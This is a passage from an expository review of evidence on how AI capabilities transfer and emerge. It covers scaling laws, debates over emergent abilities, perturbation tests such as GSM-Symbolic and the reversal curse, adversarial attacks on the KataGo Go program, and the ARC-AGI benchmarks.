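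*Emergence is Overrated* (Kilov, 2026) collects evidence of how narrow human skill is. In experiments by Gick and Holyoak from 1980, people read about a general who captures a fortress by splitting up his army and attacking from all sides at once. They then had to work out how to destroy a tumour with rays without harming the tissue around it. The solution uses the same idea, aiming many weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Only 3 of 15 people solved the problem in one experiment, but everyone did in another, where the experimenters told them to use the story. Those who failed had the knowledge they needed but did not notice that it applied.

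Experts also transfer little of their skill to other domains. Neurologists do poorly at diagnosing heart conditions. Radiologists, who search images for a living, are no better than anyone else at finding Waldo in a crowded picture. Chess masters remember positions from real games extremely well but lose most of that advantage when the pieces are placed at random. Kilov concludes that a machine made of millions of separate specialist skills should count as generally intelligent, because human intelligence is much like that. He chose his examples to support that conclusion, but broader reviews also find little far transfer, meaning transfer between dissimilar tasks. Giovanni Sala and colleagues combined many meta-analyses in 2019 and found that training in chess, music, video games or working memory produced essentially no far transfer after they accounted for placebo effects and publication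 bias.

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern called the general factor, even though practice at one task barely improves performance on distant ones. An AI could also be powerful despite weak transfer. Humans reached the Moon with specialists who could not do each other's jobs, because they could divide the work and teach one another. A machine that can train on every speciality, or copy itself and train each copy on a different one, could also combine many specialised skills.

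### Small models and unknown histories

Nearly all the evidence about skill comes from models with 8 to 35 billion parameters, which are much smaller than the best commercial systems. Most of the experiments used only 100 to 200 steps of reinforcement learning. Longer training could strengthen transfer by pushing a model to find more general methods, or weaken it by encouraging tricks that work only on the training tasks. When Liu and colleagues doubled the training in Sokoban, success there rose by another 33 points, while scores in the other environments changed by no more than about three points.

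The hardest problem in interpreting these experiments is not knowing what the models learned in pretraining. Alibaba has not published the data behind Qwen, so if a model plans better after mathematics training, the mathematics may have taught it to plan or may have revived planning skills from pretraining. If mathematics can teach planning, a system could become capable in fields that nobody prepared it for; otherwise, its range of abilities depends on what its developers included in pretraining. Pretraining experiments with code avoid this problem and find transfer, but the effects are modest and the models are the smallest of any in this section.

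## Scaling studies and emergent abilities

Scaling studies keep the training method and mix of data the same, whereas the pretraining experiments with code changed the data. Researchers train a series of models with increasing amounts of parameters, text or computation, test each one, and plot the scores against size. On some of these plots, an ability that nobody set out to teach appears abruptly. This seems to be evidence against the claim that training in one domain adds little to others, but only if the training text contained no examples of the ability.

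The most regular quantity in these studies is the pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. It is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 2.2 corresponds to a typical probability of 11 percent, and a loss of 2.0 to 14 percent. For a model with N parameters trained on D tokens, the loss closely follows a formula called a scaling law:

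loss = ε + ζ/N^a + η/D^b

Researchers estimate the five constants from small models and use them to predict the loss of large ones. The first, ε, is the loss that would remain however much the model and its training text grew. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found in *Small-Scale Experiments* that the law holds for models with as few as four million parameters, though their estimates became accurate only when they tried 256 combinations of training settings at each size. The law predicts how well a model guesses text, but not which tasks it can do.

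### Abilities that appeared with scale

The first examples came from GPT-3, which could learn a task from a few demonstrations in its prompt. Its smaller versions got almost nothing right on a test of simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers, but the version with 13 billion parameters did far better.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of such cases. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from smaller models would not have predicted it. The table gives the scale at which some of these abilities appeared.

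| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training computation (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Solving word problems better by writing out the steps | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
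| Judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

The last row shows how easy it is to conclude too much from a model's failure. GPT-3 did no better than guessing on that test, and its developers suggested that its design or training objective might be the cause. PaLM, a Google model with the same basic design, passed because it was much larger.

Better training can give a smaller model the same ability, so the sizes in the table are not fixed for each ability. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that LLaMA-13B, trained on more and better-filtered text, beat GPT-3 on MMLU with less than a tenth of the parameters.

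### Whether the scoring creates the jumps

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a task takes L steps and the model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others. If the task counts as done only when every step is right, then

chance of completing the task ≈ p^L

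| Accuracy per step | Expected errors in 50 steps | Success on a 5-step task | Success on a 50-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 59% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 2.5 | 77% | 7.7% |
| 98% | 1 | 90% | 36.4% |
| 99% | 0.5 | 95% | 60.5% |

As models improve, the average number of errors per 50-step task falls steadily from 5 to 0.5, while the share of tasks completed successfully rises from about 0.5 percent to about 60 percent. Small tests exaggerate this jump, because a model that succeeds 0.5 percent of the time has about a 60 percent chance of failing every problem in a set of 100 and so seeming to lack the ability entirely.

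Schaeffer and his co-authors checked this on four models from the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with size. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more test problems, even the smallest model did better than chance. Over 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, relied on one of two strict measures, either an exact match with the right answer or a multiple-choice mark that gives no credit for a near miss. For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the truth.

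Wei and colleagues had already found that, on six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the correct answers was improving in small models whose accuracy had not yet improved. So a jump in a published score is weak evidence of a sudden change inside the model.

The jump can still matter a great deal in practice, because many valuable tasks are all or nothing, such as a proof that fails if one step is wrong. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) note in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that the measure of most interest for policy may itself be discontinuous. The arithmetic also suggests that if general training makes a model slightly more reliable at every step, long tasks in law, engineering and computer security could all become feasible within a short time, even though no skill moved from one field to another. In real tasks, though, an error is less damaging than the formula implies,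 because a model that checks its work can recover from it.

### Jumps that remain under smoother measures

Du and colleagues trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They plotted scores on 12 tests against pretraining loss instead of model size. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, regardless of their size or the amount of training text. On eight of the tests, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a set of Chinese exam questions, and school mathematics problems in each language), scores were no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved.

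Four tests in two languages share a threshold, which is evidence that abilities in different domains improve together. This also fits the strong general factor in comparisons between models. But the result holds for one fixed body of training text. Lourie and colleagues say that models with equal loss on the same data have equal capabilities. A model's abilities at a given loss therefore depend on what its developers put in the data.

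To answer the objection about scoring, Du and colleagues rescored the two sets of exam questions using the probability the model gave to the right answer, and the threshold remained. It also appeared under the Brier score, although that measure was already improving before the threshold. But both exams are multiple-choice, so the threshold may partly reflect the model learning the answer format.

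Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found evidence of this problem. They replaced part of a small Qwen model with random numbers and retrained it on news text mixed with exam questions, repeating this 80 times with different random numbers. When exam questions made up 5 percent of the text, most copies scored near zero because they did not give valid answers. At 10 percent, the copies split into two groups, one still near zero and one at 25 percent (the level of guessing) or above. Above 20 percent, every copy learned to answer properly. The split remained under a smooth measure. So part of the apparent sudden gain in knowledge on such exams probably came from models learning how to answer multiple-choice questions.

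The same team trained small networks of several sizes, hundreds of each, to add numbers, then tested them on numbers longer than any in training. At many sizes, some networks succeeded and others failed, with few in between. As size increased, the share that succeeded rose gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. Developers usually train only one large model of each size, so they would see a jump even though the chance of success had changed little.

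Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, traced some jumps in ability to specific attention heads, the components of a language model that determine which earlier words it uses to predict the next one. They studied ten training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. On a task that required continuing a repeated sequence, all the networks of the two largest sizes succeeded, but some of the smaller ones never did. The ability appeared at a different point in each run, on average earlier in larger networks, and just as certain heads learned which earlier words to use. Copying the attention patterns of 16 heads into a version saved before the jump recovered most of the missing performance.

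These networks are small and their tasks are simple, but they show that some jumps are real events in training. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, similarly concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported cases of emergence but not all.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

Even a real jump in performance may not involve transfer. Web text contains plenty of arithmetic problems and exam questions, so a large model's success at either may only mean that it finally learned something that was already in its training data.

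Many emergent abilities may be a single ability called in-context learning, which is learning from examples in the prompt without any change to the model's parameters. Most entries on the list by Wei and colleagues depend on worked examples in the prompt. If large models learn from these examples well and small ones do so badly, large models will pass dozens of tests that small ones fail, even though only one ability has improved. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses this view and notes that in-context learning improves with scale but is vulnerable to shifts in the data.

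A simple form of in-context learning needs only two kinds of attention head. Suppose a prompt contains "Smith Paris" and later "Smith" again. A previous-token head records, at the word "Paris", that the word before it was "Smith". At the second "Smith", an induction head finds the place with that record and copies the word there, so the model predicts "Paris". The mechanism works for any pair of words, even if the model has never seen them together.

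This explanation shortens the list of emergent abilities but gives the critics little support, because a skill that applies to any task someone can demonstrate is about as transferable as a skill can be. The skill works only when the examples and the model's existing knowledge together contain enough information to solve the task.

The most direct test uses a model whose training text could not have covered the subject. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, when there were no digital computers. They gave it and similar smaller models a few short Python programs and asked for new ones, allowing 100 attempts at each problem. The models solved some problems and improved slowly with scale. In one case, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter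 five places along the alphabet. The model wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus.

That result shows a real but very modest ability outside the training data. Every correct program was either a simple one-line program or a small change to one of the examples, and with 100 attempts some may have been correct by chance. Models of the same design trained on web text, which includes code, did much better. The date filter was also imperfect, since the model has information about the United Nations, so a little writing about computers may have got through. At this scale, most of a modern model's programming skill comes from training on code.

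### Combining skills

A model could also do something new by combining skills it already has. In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) use scaling laws and simplifying statistical assumptions to derive that a model should become competent at combinations of several skills at nearly the same scale as at each skill alone. A thousand skills form about 8 trillion sets of five, far too many for any training text to include an example of each, so a model that could use most of these sets would be handling many combinations that were absent from its training text.

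Skill-Mix, a test that asks a model to use several named language skills together in a short piece of writing, offers some support. According to *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024), GPT-4 could combine five or six skills, while the smaller LLaMA-2-70B-Chat struggled with three. However, writing leaves room for error, and the skills all belong to one domain.

Stricter tests are less encouraging. In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave models prompts with examples of simple tasks, then set a task that combined them. The simple examples could make performance worse, because models often failed to recognize which skill belonged to which step.

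*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) tested whether models could combine skills they had learned separately, such as operations on digits. Researchers taught each skill by adding a small block of new parameters and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. When they used two blocks at once in a single pass, the model completed the combined task at most 7.6 percent of the time on average. When they ran the model twice, applying one skill to the result of the other, it succeeded 88 to 100 percent of the time. An agent can avoid this weakness by writing down intermediate results if it knows which skills to use and in what order. In this study, the researchers supplied that information.

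Ordinary pretraining also teaches models to combine skills, usually after they have learned the separate skills. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked how nine models of up to 13 billion parameters performed on 53 simple tasks and 38 combinations during pretraining. For example, one simple task is turning "run" into "running", and one combination is turning it into "RUNNING". The combinations mostly appeared after the simple tasks they depended on. Most of those that involved spelling a word backwards never did, so learning the parts does not guarantee that a model can combine them.

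### Predicting when an ability will arrive

Models from different families learned these 91 tasks in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. The same team used this regularity to predict the learning curve of each combined task from the curves of the tasks that produced the most similar internal activity in the model. The predictions accounted for 68 to 84 percent of the variation, depending on the model.

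Predicting an ability that no current model has is harder, because current models' scores show no trend to extend. Snell and colleagues addressed this by fine-tuning weak models on the task, which lets them rise above chance at a higher pretraining loss than they otherwise would. Fine-tuning on more examples raises that loss further. They varied the number of examples, fitted a curve to the points where success began, and extended it back to the few examples that fit in a prompt. On four tests, including MMLU and school mathematics, the prediction was within 0.1 of the loss at which the ability had appeared. In some cases, the method worked using models trained with a quarter of the computation needed for the ability to appear. However, researchers already knew when these abilities had appeared, which makes the test easier than a real forecast.

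For tasks on which models already have some success, results depend heavily on the method. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39 percent) showed smooth, predictable improvement as loss fell. On others, scores got worse, rose and then fell, jumped, or followed no clear trend. Details of the set-up could change the pattern. Scores on one test of common sense were erratic in one study but followed a clean trend in another.

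Later methods predict scores more accurately. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, predicted scores directly from the training budget. This avoids the added error of predicting the loss first. They tested the method on models of up to 17 billion parameters. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a network that learns how scores tend to develop by training on the histories of many public models. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percent, compared with 3.56 percent for a standard S-shaped curve. An average over many tasks can still hide a large error on a task where scores rise suddenly.

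In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) extended the trend in models' overall ratings and converted the ratings into scores on agent tasks. In February 2025 they predicted that by the start of 2026 the best agents would solve 87 percent of SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems. The forecast seems to have been a few points too high, since Anthropic reported 80.9 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025.

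The most precise forecasts of when an ability will emerge come from tracking the mechanism behind it as it forms. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 tiny networks that differed only in their random starting points. In every network, the previous-token head, part of the copying mechanism, formed before the network could copy repeated sequences. The median lead was 975 training steps, or about 15 percent of the training run. Howe calibrated the forecast on half of the runs, and its 300-step windows contained the start of copying in all 15 of the others. With the rule fixed in advance, the forecast was right in 10 of 10 runs of a wider network and 9 of 10 runs on a different artificial language.

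The method also failed when the previous-token head was useful for something other than copying. Howe designed a language with this property and used it to train ten networks that could not learn to copy. The head formed in all ten and gave a false alarm each time. Requiring a second sign, early improvement in copying itself, removed the false alarms.

Someone has to name the ability before using any of these methods. Snell's method also requires examples to train on, and Howe's requires knowing which mechanism produces the ability. Researchers know the mechanism for copying a sequence, but not for planning a project or persuading a person.

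## Tests built to expose failures of generalization

A model can get the same score from a skill that covers a whole subject or from long training on questions much like those in the test. To tell the two apart, researchers take a task that a model does well, change something that should not matter to anyone who understands the task, and test the model again. If performance falls, the model's skill is narrower than its score suggested. A skill that fails after a small change inside its own domain is unlikely to help much in another.

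*TsuGO* (2026) gives language models 300 Go problems about saving or capturing a group of stones, then rotates the board, reflects it or swaps the colours. These changes leave the right move in the same place relative to the stones. A model that gives the same wrong answer to every version may be following a mistaken rule. One that solves a problem but fails on its mirror image has probably learned the layout. A model that passes may still have seen the problems in training.

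Most disputes about these tests are over whether the change made the problems harder for everyone. If it did, a model's lower score is weak evidence that it lacks understanding.

### Altered rules and reworded problems

In 2023 Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues gave models familiar tasks under unfamiliar rules. For example, 27 + 62 is 89 in base 10 but 100 in base 9, where each column carries at nine instead of ten. GPT-4 was almost perfect at two-digit addition in base 10 but far worse in base 9. It also did worse at programming when lists were numbered from one instead of zero, and at chess openings when the knights and bishops were swapped. It still beat chance on most of the altered tasks, so it had learned part of the general procedure as well as a lot that applied only to the usual case.

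A person used to counting in tens would also make mistakes in base 9, but could get the answer right by slowing down. Reasoning models let researchers test whether language models could do the same. In 2023, Thomas McCoy and colleagues found that GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51 percent of the time when the hidden message was a likely sequence of words, and 13 percent when it was an unlikely one. A year later they tested o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It did much better, especially on rare versions of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word, but it was still better at likely versions than unlikely ones.

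For *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 questions from a popular test of school mathematics into templates and filled each with 50 different sets of names and numbers. Most models scored somewhat lower on the new versions than on the originals, and changing the numbers hurt more than changing the names. Scores also varied between the 50 sets, but chance explains some of that. If a model gets 90 percent of questions right, its score on a set of 100 has a standard deviation of up to √(0.9 × 0.1/100), or 3 points. The drop from the original scores is better evidence that models had been trained on the original questions. GPT-4o, the strongest ordinary model in the comparison, scored about 95 percent on both versions.

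Adding an irrelevant remark lowered accuracy far more, by up to 65 points, and even o1-preview lost 17.5. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. The total is 190, but several models subtracted the five small ones. Such a remark might confuse a pupil too, since school problems rarely include a number that has no use.

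In a 2025 experiment, Meghana Rajeev and colleagues used an automated search to find sentences that would distract reasoning models from mathematics problems. The models were more likely to answer wrongly when a problem included a remark that cats sleep for most of their lives. The sentences the search found roughly tripled the error rate of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, though only from a very low level. By then, randomly rewording a school problem had little effect on the best models, but a deliberate search could still find wording that led them to make more errors.

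General-purpose models have since solved new olympiad problems and unpublished physics problems. They could not have done that by recalling solutions to reworded textbook exercises, so the poor results of 2023 and 2024 do not apply to the leading models of 2026.

### Puzzles of rising length

Another way to test a skill is to make the problem longer without changing its rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The same short procedure works for any number of disks, but n disks take at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Three disks need 7 moves, ten need 1,023 and twenty need more than a million.

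*The Illusion of Thinking*, published in June 2025 by Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, tested models on this puzzle and three others. Reasoning models did better than ordinary ones on puzzles of medium length, but beyond a certain length both kinds got nothing right. As the puzzles approached that length, the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the procedure for the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on a Hanoi puzzle of 31 moves but failed a river-crossing puzzle of 11 moves.

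The scoring explains part of the collapse. One wrong move makes the whole answer count as wrong, so small error rates compound, as they did in the scaling studies. With the same 99.9 percent accuracy on each move, a model would solve the ten-disk puzzle about 36 percent of the time and the fifteen-disk puzzle essentially never.

Alex Lawsen published the best-known reply within days, with Anthropic's Claude Opus as co-author. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* pointed out that a full list of moves for the larger towers would not fit within the models' output limits, and that some models wrote that they were stopping for that reason. Several models wrote a correct program when asked for one that prints the moves for fifteen disks. Some of the river-crossing puzzles also had no solution, so the Apple team had marked models wrong for not solving them. Lawsen later explained that the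 reply had begun as a joke and contained mistakes, but the point about impossible puzzles was correct.

Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues then repeated the tests and found faults on both sides. When they used only solvable river crossings, models solved puzzles with more than a hundred pairs of travellers. But models still failed at the Tower of Hanoi with about eight disks, even when they could give the moves in stages, so the output limit did not fully explain the failures.

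In November 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues solved the twenty-disk puzzle, which takes over a million moves, without an error. For each move, they made several separate calls to a small language model and chose the answer by vote. The result shows that a task's length need not stop a system that can break the task up and check each part. The researchers supplied the division into steps, however, so they did not test whether a model could find it alone. The original finding is better evidence about how reliably a model from early 2025 could write out a long answer unaided than about whether it could reason.

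### Facts learned in one direction

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) described a failure that has lasted longer. The researchers invented people, such as a film director called Daphne Barrington, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on 30 wordings of each fact about them. All the wordings of a given fact used the same order, either name first or description first. The researchers then asked the model about each fact in both directions.

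| Order in training | Correct when asked in that order | Correct when asked in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

In the second group, when given the description, the model assigned the correct name no higher a probability than a random one. Larger models, more data and extra examples of other facts in both orders did not help. The models could easily reverse a fact that was in the prompt, so the failure was limited to using facts stored during training.

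The team found a similar gap with facts about real people. GPT-4 could name a famous person's parent 79 percent of the time, but when given the parent, it named the famous child only 33 percent of the time. This result is harder to interpret, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in the training text, and GPT-4 may have learned to avoid questions about private people.

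Later experiments trace the failure to what the model has to predict during training. A model that always reads "Daphne Barrington" before "director" is trained to predict the description from the name, but not the reverse. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) found that the gap almost disappears when training presents facts in both orders. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared ordinary training with methods that hide words anywhere in a sentence and make the model fill them in. Ordinary training still gave scores near zero in reverse. Two fill-in methods scored 86 and 45 percent on invented celebrities, but both dropped to zero when training never hid the name.

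Even the successful models seemed to store a fact and its reverse as two separate facts. Coda-Forno and colleagues compared the internal activity for a fact with the activity for its reverse, and found that they differed about as much as the activity for two different facts. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, raised the success rate on reversed facts from near zero to 50 percent in a one-billion-parameter model by changing the mix of training data, so ordinary models can at least partly overcome the problem.

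Recent commercial models still find reversed questions harder than direct ones. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts, judging by their answers when shown the passage leading up to each one, but without reasoning first they could not reliably recall 25 to 33 percent. When models only had to pick the answer from a list, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones, so the missing facts were usually stored but hard to retrieve. Reasoning first let models recall 40 to 65 percent of the stored facts that they could not otherwise recall reliably.

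Lee wrote that knowledge, unlike computing power, is not fungible. Knowledge that a model absorbs in training is indeed less flexible than it looks, even within a single fact. But a model can use the same knowledge flexibly once it is in the prompt, and an agent that can look things up can put it there.

### Weak opponents that beat superhuman Go programs

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested KataGo, the strongest open Go program, because Go programs should be hard to exploit. They are further above human level than language models are in most subjects, and playing against an opponent that is trying to win ought to expose their weaknesses during training. KataGo learns by self-play, as AlphaZero does, and searches through possible continuations before each move.

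The team trained an attacker by having it play thousands of games against a frozen copy of KataGo and learn only from its own moves. The attacker could use KataGo's network to evaluate any position but could not see its parameters. Training the first attacker took 0.13 percent as much computation as training KataGo. It won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search, by luring KataGo into passing too early and ending the game while KataGo was behind on points.

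After the team blocked that trick with a simple rule, a second attacker learned a better one. It gets KataGo to build a ring of connected stones around a small enemy group, then slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo evaluates the ring as safe until the attacker can capture all of it. The attacker was trained with less than 14 percent of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won more than 97 percent of games against a version searching deeply enough to be superhuman. It still won 72 percent when KataGo examined ten million positions per move.

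Amateurs easily beat the attacker, even though it beats KataGo and KataGo beats amateurs. These players therefore can't be ranked on a single scale of Go skill. The attack also worked on other leading Go programs, and human experts learned to carry it out without a computer.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already implemented the first by adding ring positions to the program's training. For the second, the team trained KataGo through nine rounds of attack and defence. For the third, they built a new program that used a transformer, the type of network used in language models, instead of the usual convolutional network, which analyses the board in small patches. All three defended programs lost to attackers trained against them.

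| Defence | Attacker's wins | Positions the defender examined per move |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, December 2023 version | 91% (with a new trick that involves no ring) | 512 |
| Practice on ring positions, May 2024 version | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 81% | 512 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence (a different attacker) | 42% | 65,536 |
| Transformer network | 78% | 65,536 |

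The defences made attacks require more computation and often made them less effective. The attacker that won 81 percent of its games against the nine-round defender won only 4 percent when that defender examined 4,096 positions per move. Each defender learned to beat the attacks it had practised against, but it did not learn that a ring of stones can be captured like any other group, a general idea that a novice can pick up in minutes. Small changes in the size of the ring or in the stones inside it were enough to fool the defender again.

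*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reported more success with a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. It cut the estimated chance that the attack would succeed from 70 to 24 percent. But the estimate comes from 24 recorded games, and Tseng and colleagues had found that a fixed attack is easy to defend against. KataGo switched to transformer networks in August 2026, but the switch alone is no reason to expect the weakness to disappear, because the transformer program from 2024 lost to a newly trained attacker.

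### ARC-AGI and the ability to acquire skills

In 2017, Chollet denied that general intelligence exists. Two years later, in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, he proposed a way to measure degrees of it. He distinguished skill from the ability to acquire it. With enough training data or built-in knowledge, a system can reach almost any level of skill at a fixed task, so a chess program's rating is little evidence of how intelligent it is. His measure is how efficiently a system acquires new skills, allowing for what it already knows and how much practice it gets.

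His Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, puts this into practice with puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a rule is applied, such as filling every enclosed shape, and the solver must apply the same rule to a new grid. The puzzles rely only on ideas that small children have, such as objects, counting and symmetry. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorizing old answers should not help.

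| Version | What the solver has to do | Early result |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Infer one rule from a few examples, in about 30 seconds for a person | About 20% for the winner of a 2020 competition |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | Infer several rules that interact, in about 5 minutes for a person | 24% for the winner of the 2025 competition |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Discover the rules and the goal of an unfamiliar game by playing it | Below 1% for the leading AI systems |

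AI systems took much longer to score well on ARC-AGI-1 than on ARC-AGI-2. Scores on ARC-AGI-1 stayed low for five years while language models grew enormously. In December 2024 a version of OpenAI's o3 reached 87.5 percent, using a great deal of computation per puzzle. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2 in February 2026, less than a year after the test was released.

In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, doubts that broader ability accounts for all of this. A program can easily check solutions to the puzzles, so a developer can have a model invent new puzzles, solve them and train on the correct solutions, millions of times over. A model with that much practice hardly has to adapt to anything new. As evidence, the foundation cites Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning on a puzzle that contained only numbers. The prompt mentioned neither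 ARC-AGI nor colours, yet the model wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours that ARC-AGI assigns to those numbers. The model had clearly seen the puzzles before, but this doesn't show how much the practice raised its score.

*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that a network with seven million parameters scored 45 percent on ARC-AGI-1, and one with only 76,000 parameters scored between 20 and 34 percent. Neither can hold a conversation or write a program. A system can therefore reach a score that would have been remarkable for a language model in 2023 without having any broad ability.

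The gains may also reflect real improvement. The jump on ARC-AGI-1 came with the first reasoning models, which improved at mathematics and programming at the same time, and the ARC Prize Foundation credits them with some ability to handle new problems. It reports that in March 2026 the latest models without reasoning still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1. More practice on puzzles cannot easily explain why reasoning before answering made such a difference. Practice and real improvement probably both contributed, and the published scores cannot separate their effects.

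ARC-AGI-3 makes this kind of practice harder. The solver sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, has a handful of actions and gets no instructions. It has to work out what the actions do, what counts as winning and how to win, through at least six levels of increasing difficulty. The designers avoided anything that resembled an existing video game, and people can solve every environment. The score depends on how many actions a system takes compared with people, so a system that wins with many extra actions gets less credit. The fall from over 80 percent on ARC-AGI-2 to below 1 percent on ARC-AGI-3 therefore reflects a new kind of task and a stricter measure as well as a lack of general ability. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24 percent to 84.6 percent within months, so a launch score is a poor guide to how long a test will last.

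The foundation concludes that reasoning models can automate any domain where they have enough background knowledge and an exact way to check answers, while human reasoning "is not bound by domain knowledge". Its view of models agrees with Epoch AI's contingent world, in which abilities arrive one by one as developers pay for them. But it overstates how general human reasoning is, since people's expertise seldom carries over to distant fields.

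### Why competence comes out uneven

In large models, nobody knows exactly which intermediate steps a task requires or which of them the model has learned. In *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, Tsiokos (2026) avoided this problem by training small networks, each with about 40,000 parameters, on a task built from two known parts.

In the first part, a board holds four numbers spread over five slots, and each slot has a sum. Only the first slot's sum determines whether the board is low, neutral or high. In the second part, a hidden switch turns on after a high board, turns off after a low one and stays as it was after a neutral one. The next board is low, neutral or high with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 when the switch is off, and 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 when it is on. The network receives a series of boards, without the sums or the state of the switch, and has to predict these probabilities.

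On average the networks were almost perfect, with an error less than a thirtieth of the limit Tsiokos had set. But on some specially constructed series, their probabilities were off by about 0.25. That is the difference between the two sets of chances, so they were predicting as if the switch were in the wrong position.

Tsiokos then used a simple classifier to read the sums from the networks' internal activity. It was right 97 to 98 percent of the time for the first slot. For the other four slots, its accuracy fell from about 30 percent to between 5 and 10 percent as the networks trained. The networks had learned the part of the arithmetic they needed for their predictions and made the rest harder to read. In a later set of runs, nearly all the boards the networks misclassified had sums close to a boundary between categories, where a small error changes the answer.

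Some networks learned to output mostly correct sums but did not use them in their predictions. Connecting the sums to the predictions reduced the number of misread boards by a factor of 1.3 to 17. Even networks that received the exact sums misread between 10 and 317 boards when the sums came as ordinary numbers, compared with at most 2 when they came as separate yes-or-no signals. Tsiokos also took a network that computed every sum correctly and trained it further on prediction alone, and a single update made most of its answers wrong.

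Later networks failed on 42 constructed series, and none of the causes Tsiokos checked explained 19 of those failures. The networks are also tiny, and each condition had only three runs, so the numbers do not carry over to language models.

The two most stubborn failures fit the main pattern. A network learns what its training makes it predict. Coda-Forno and colleagues found that a model recalls a name from a description only if training sometimes makes it predict the name. Go programs that play against copies of themselves seldom meet large rings, because neither side has learned to build or attack them. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a more likely cause of the weakness than the use of convolutional networks, because the transformer program shared it. KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks judge a group's safety by a local method that fails on large rings.

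Adding the missing cases to the training, the obvious remedy on this account, works for reversed facts but worked only partly for Go. Tsiokos found that adding boards near the boundaries did not reliably remove the errors there. Adding cases is straightforward when someone can list them, as with facts in two orders, but much harder when an opponent can keep inventing new ones.

### What an error or a score can prove

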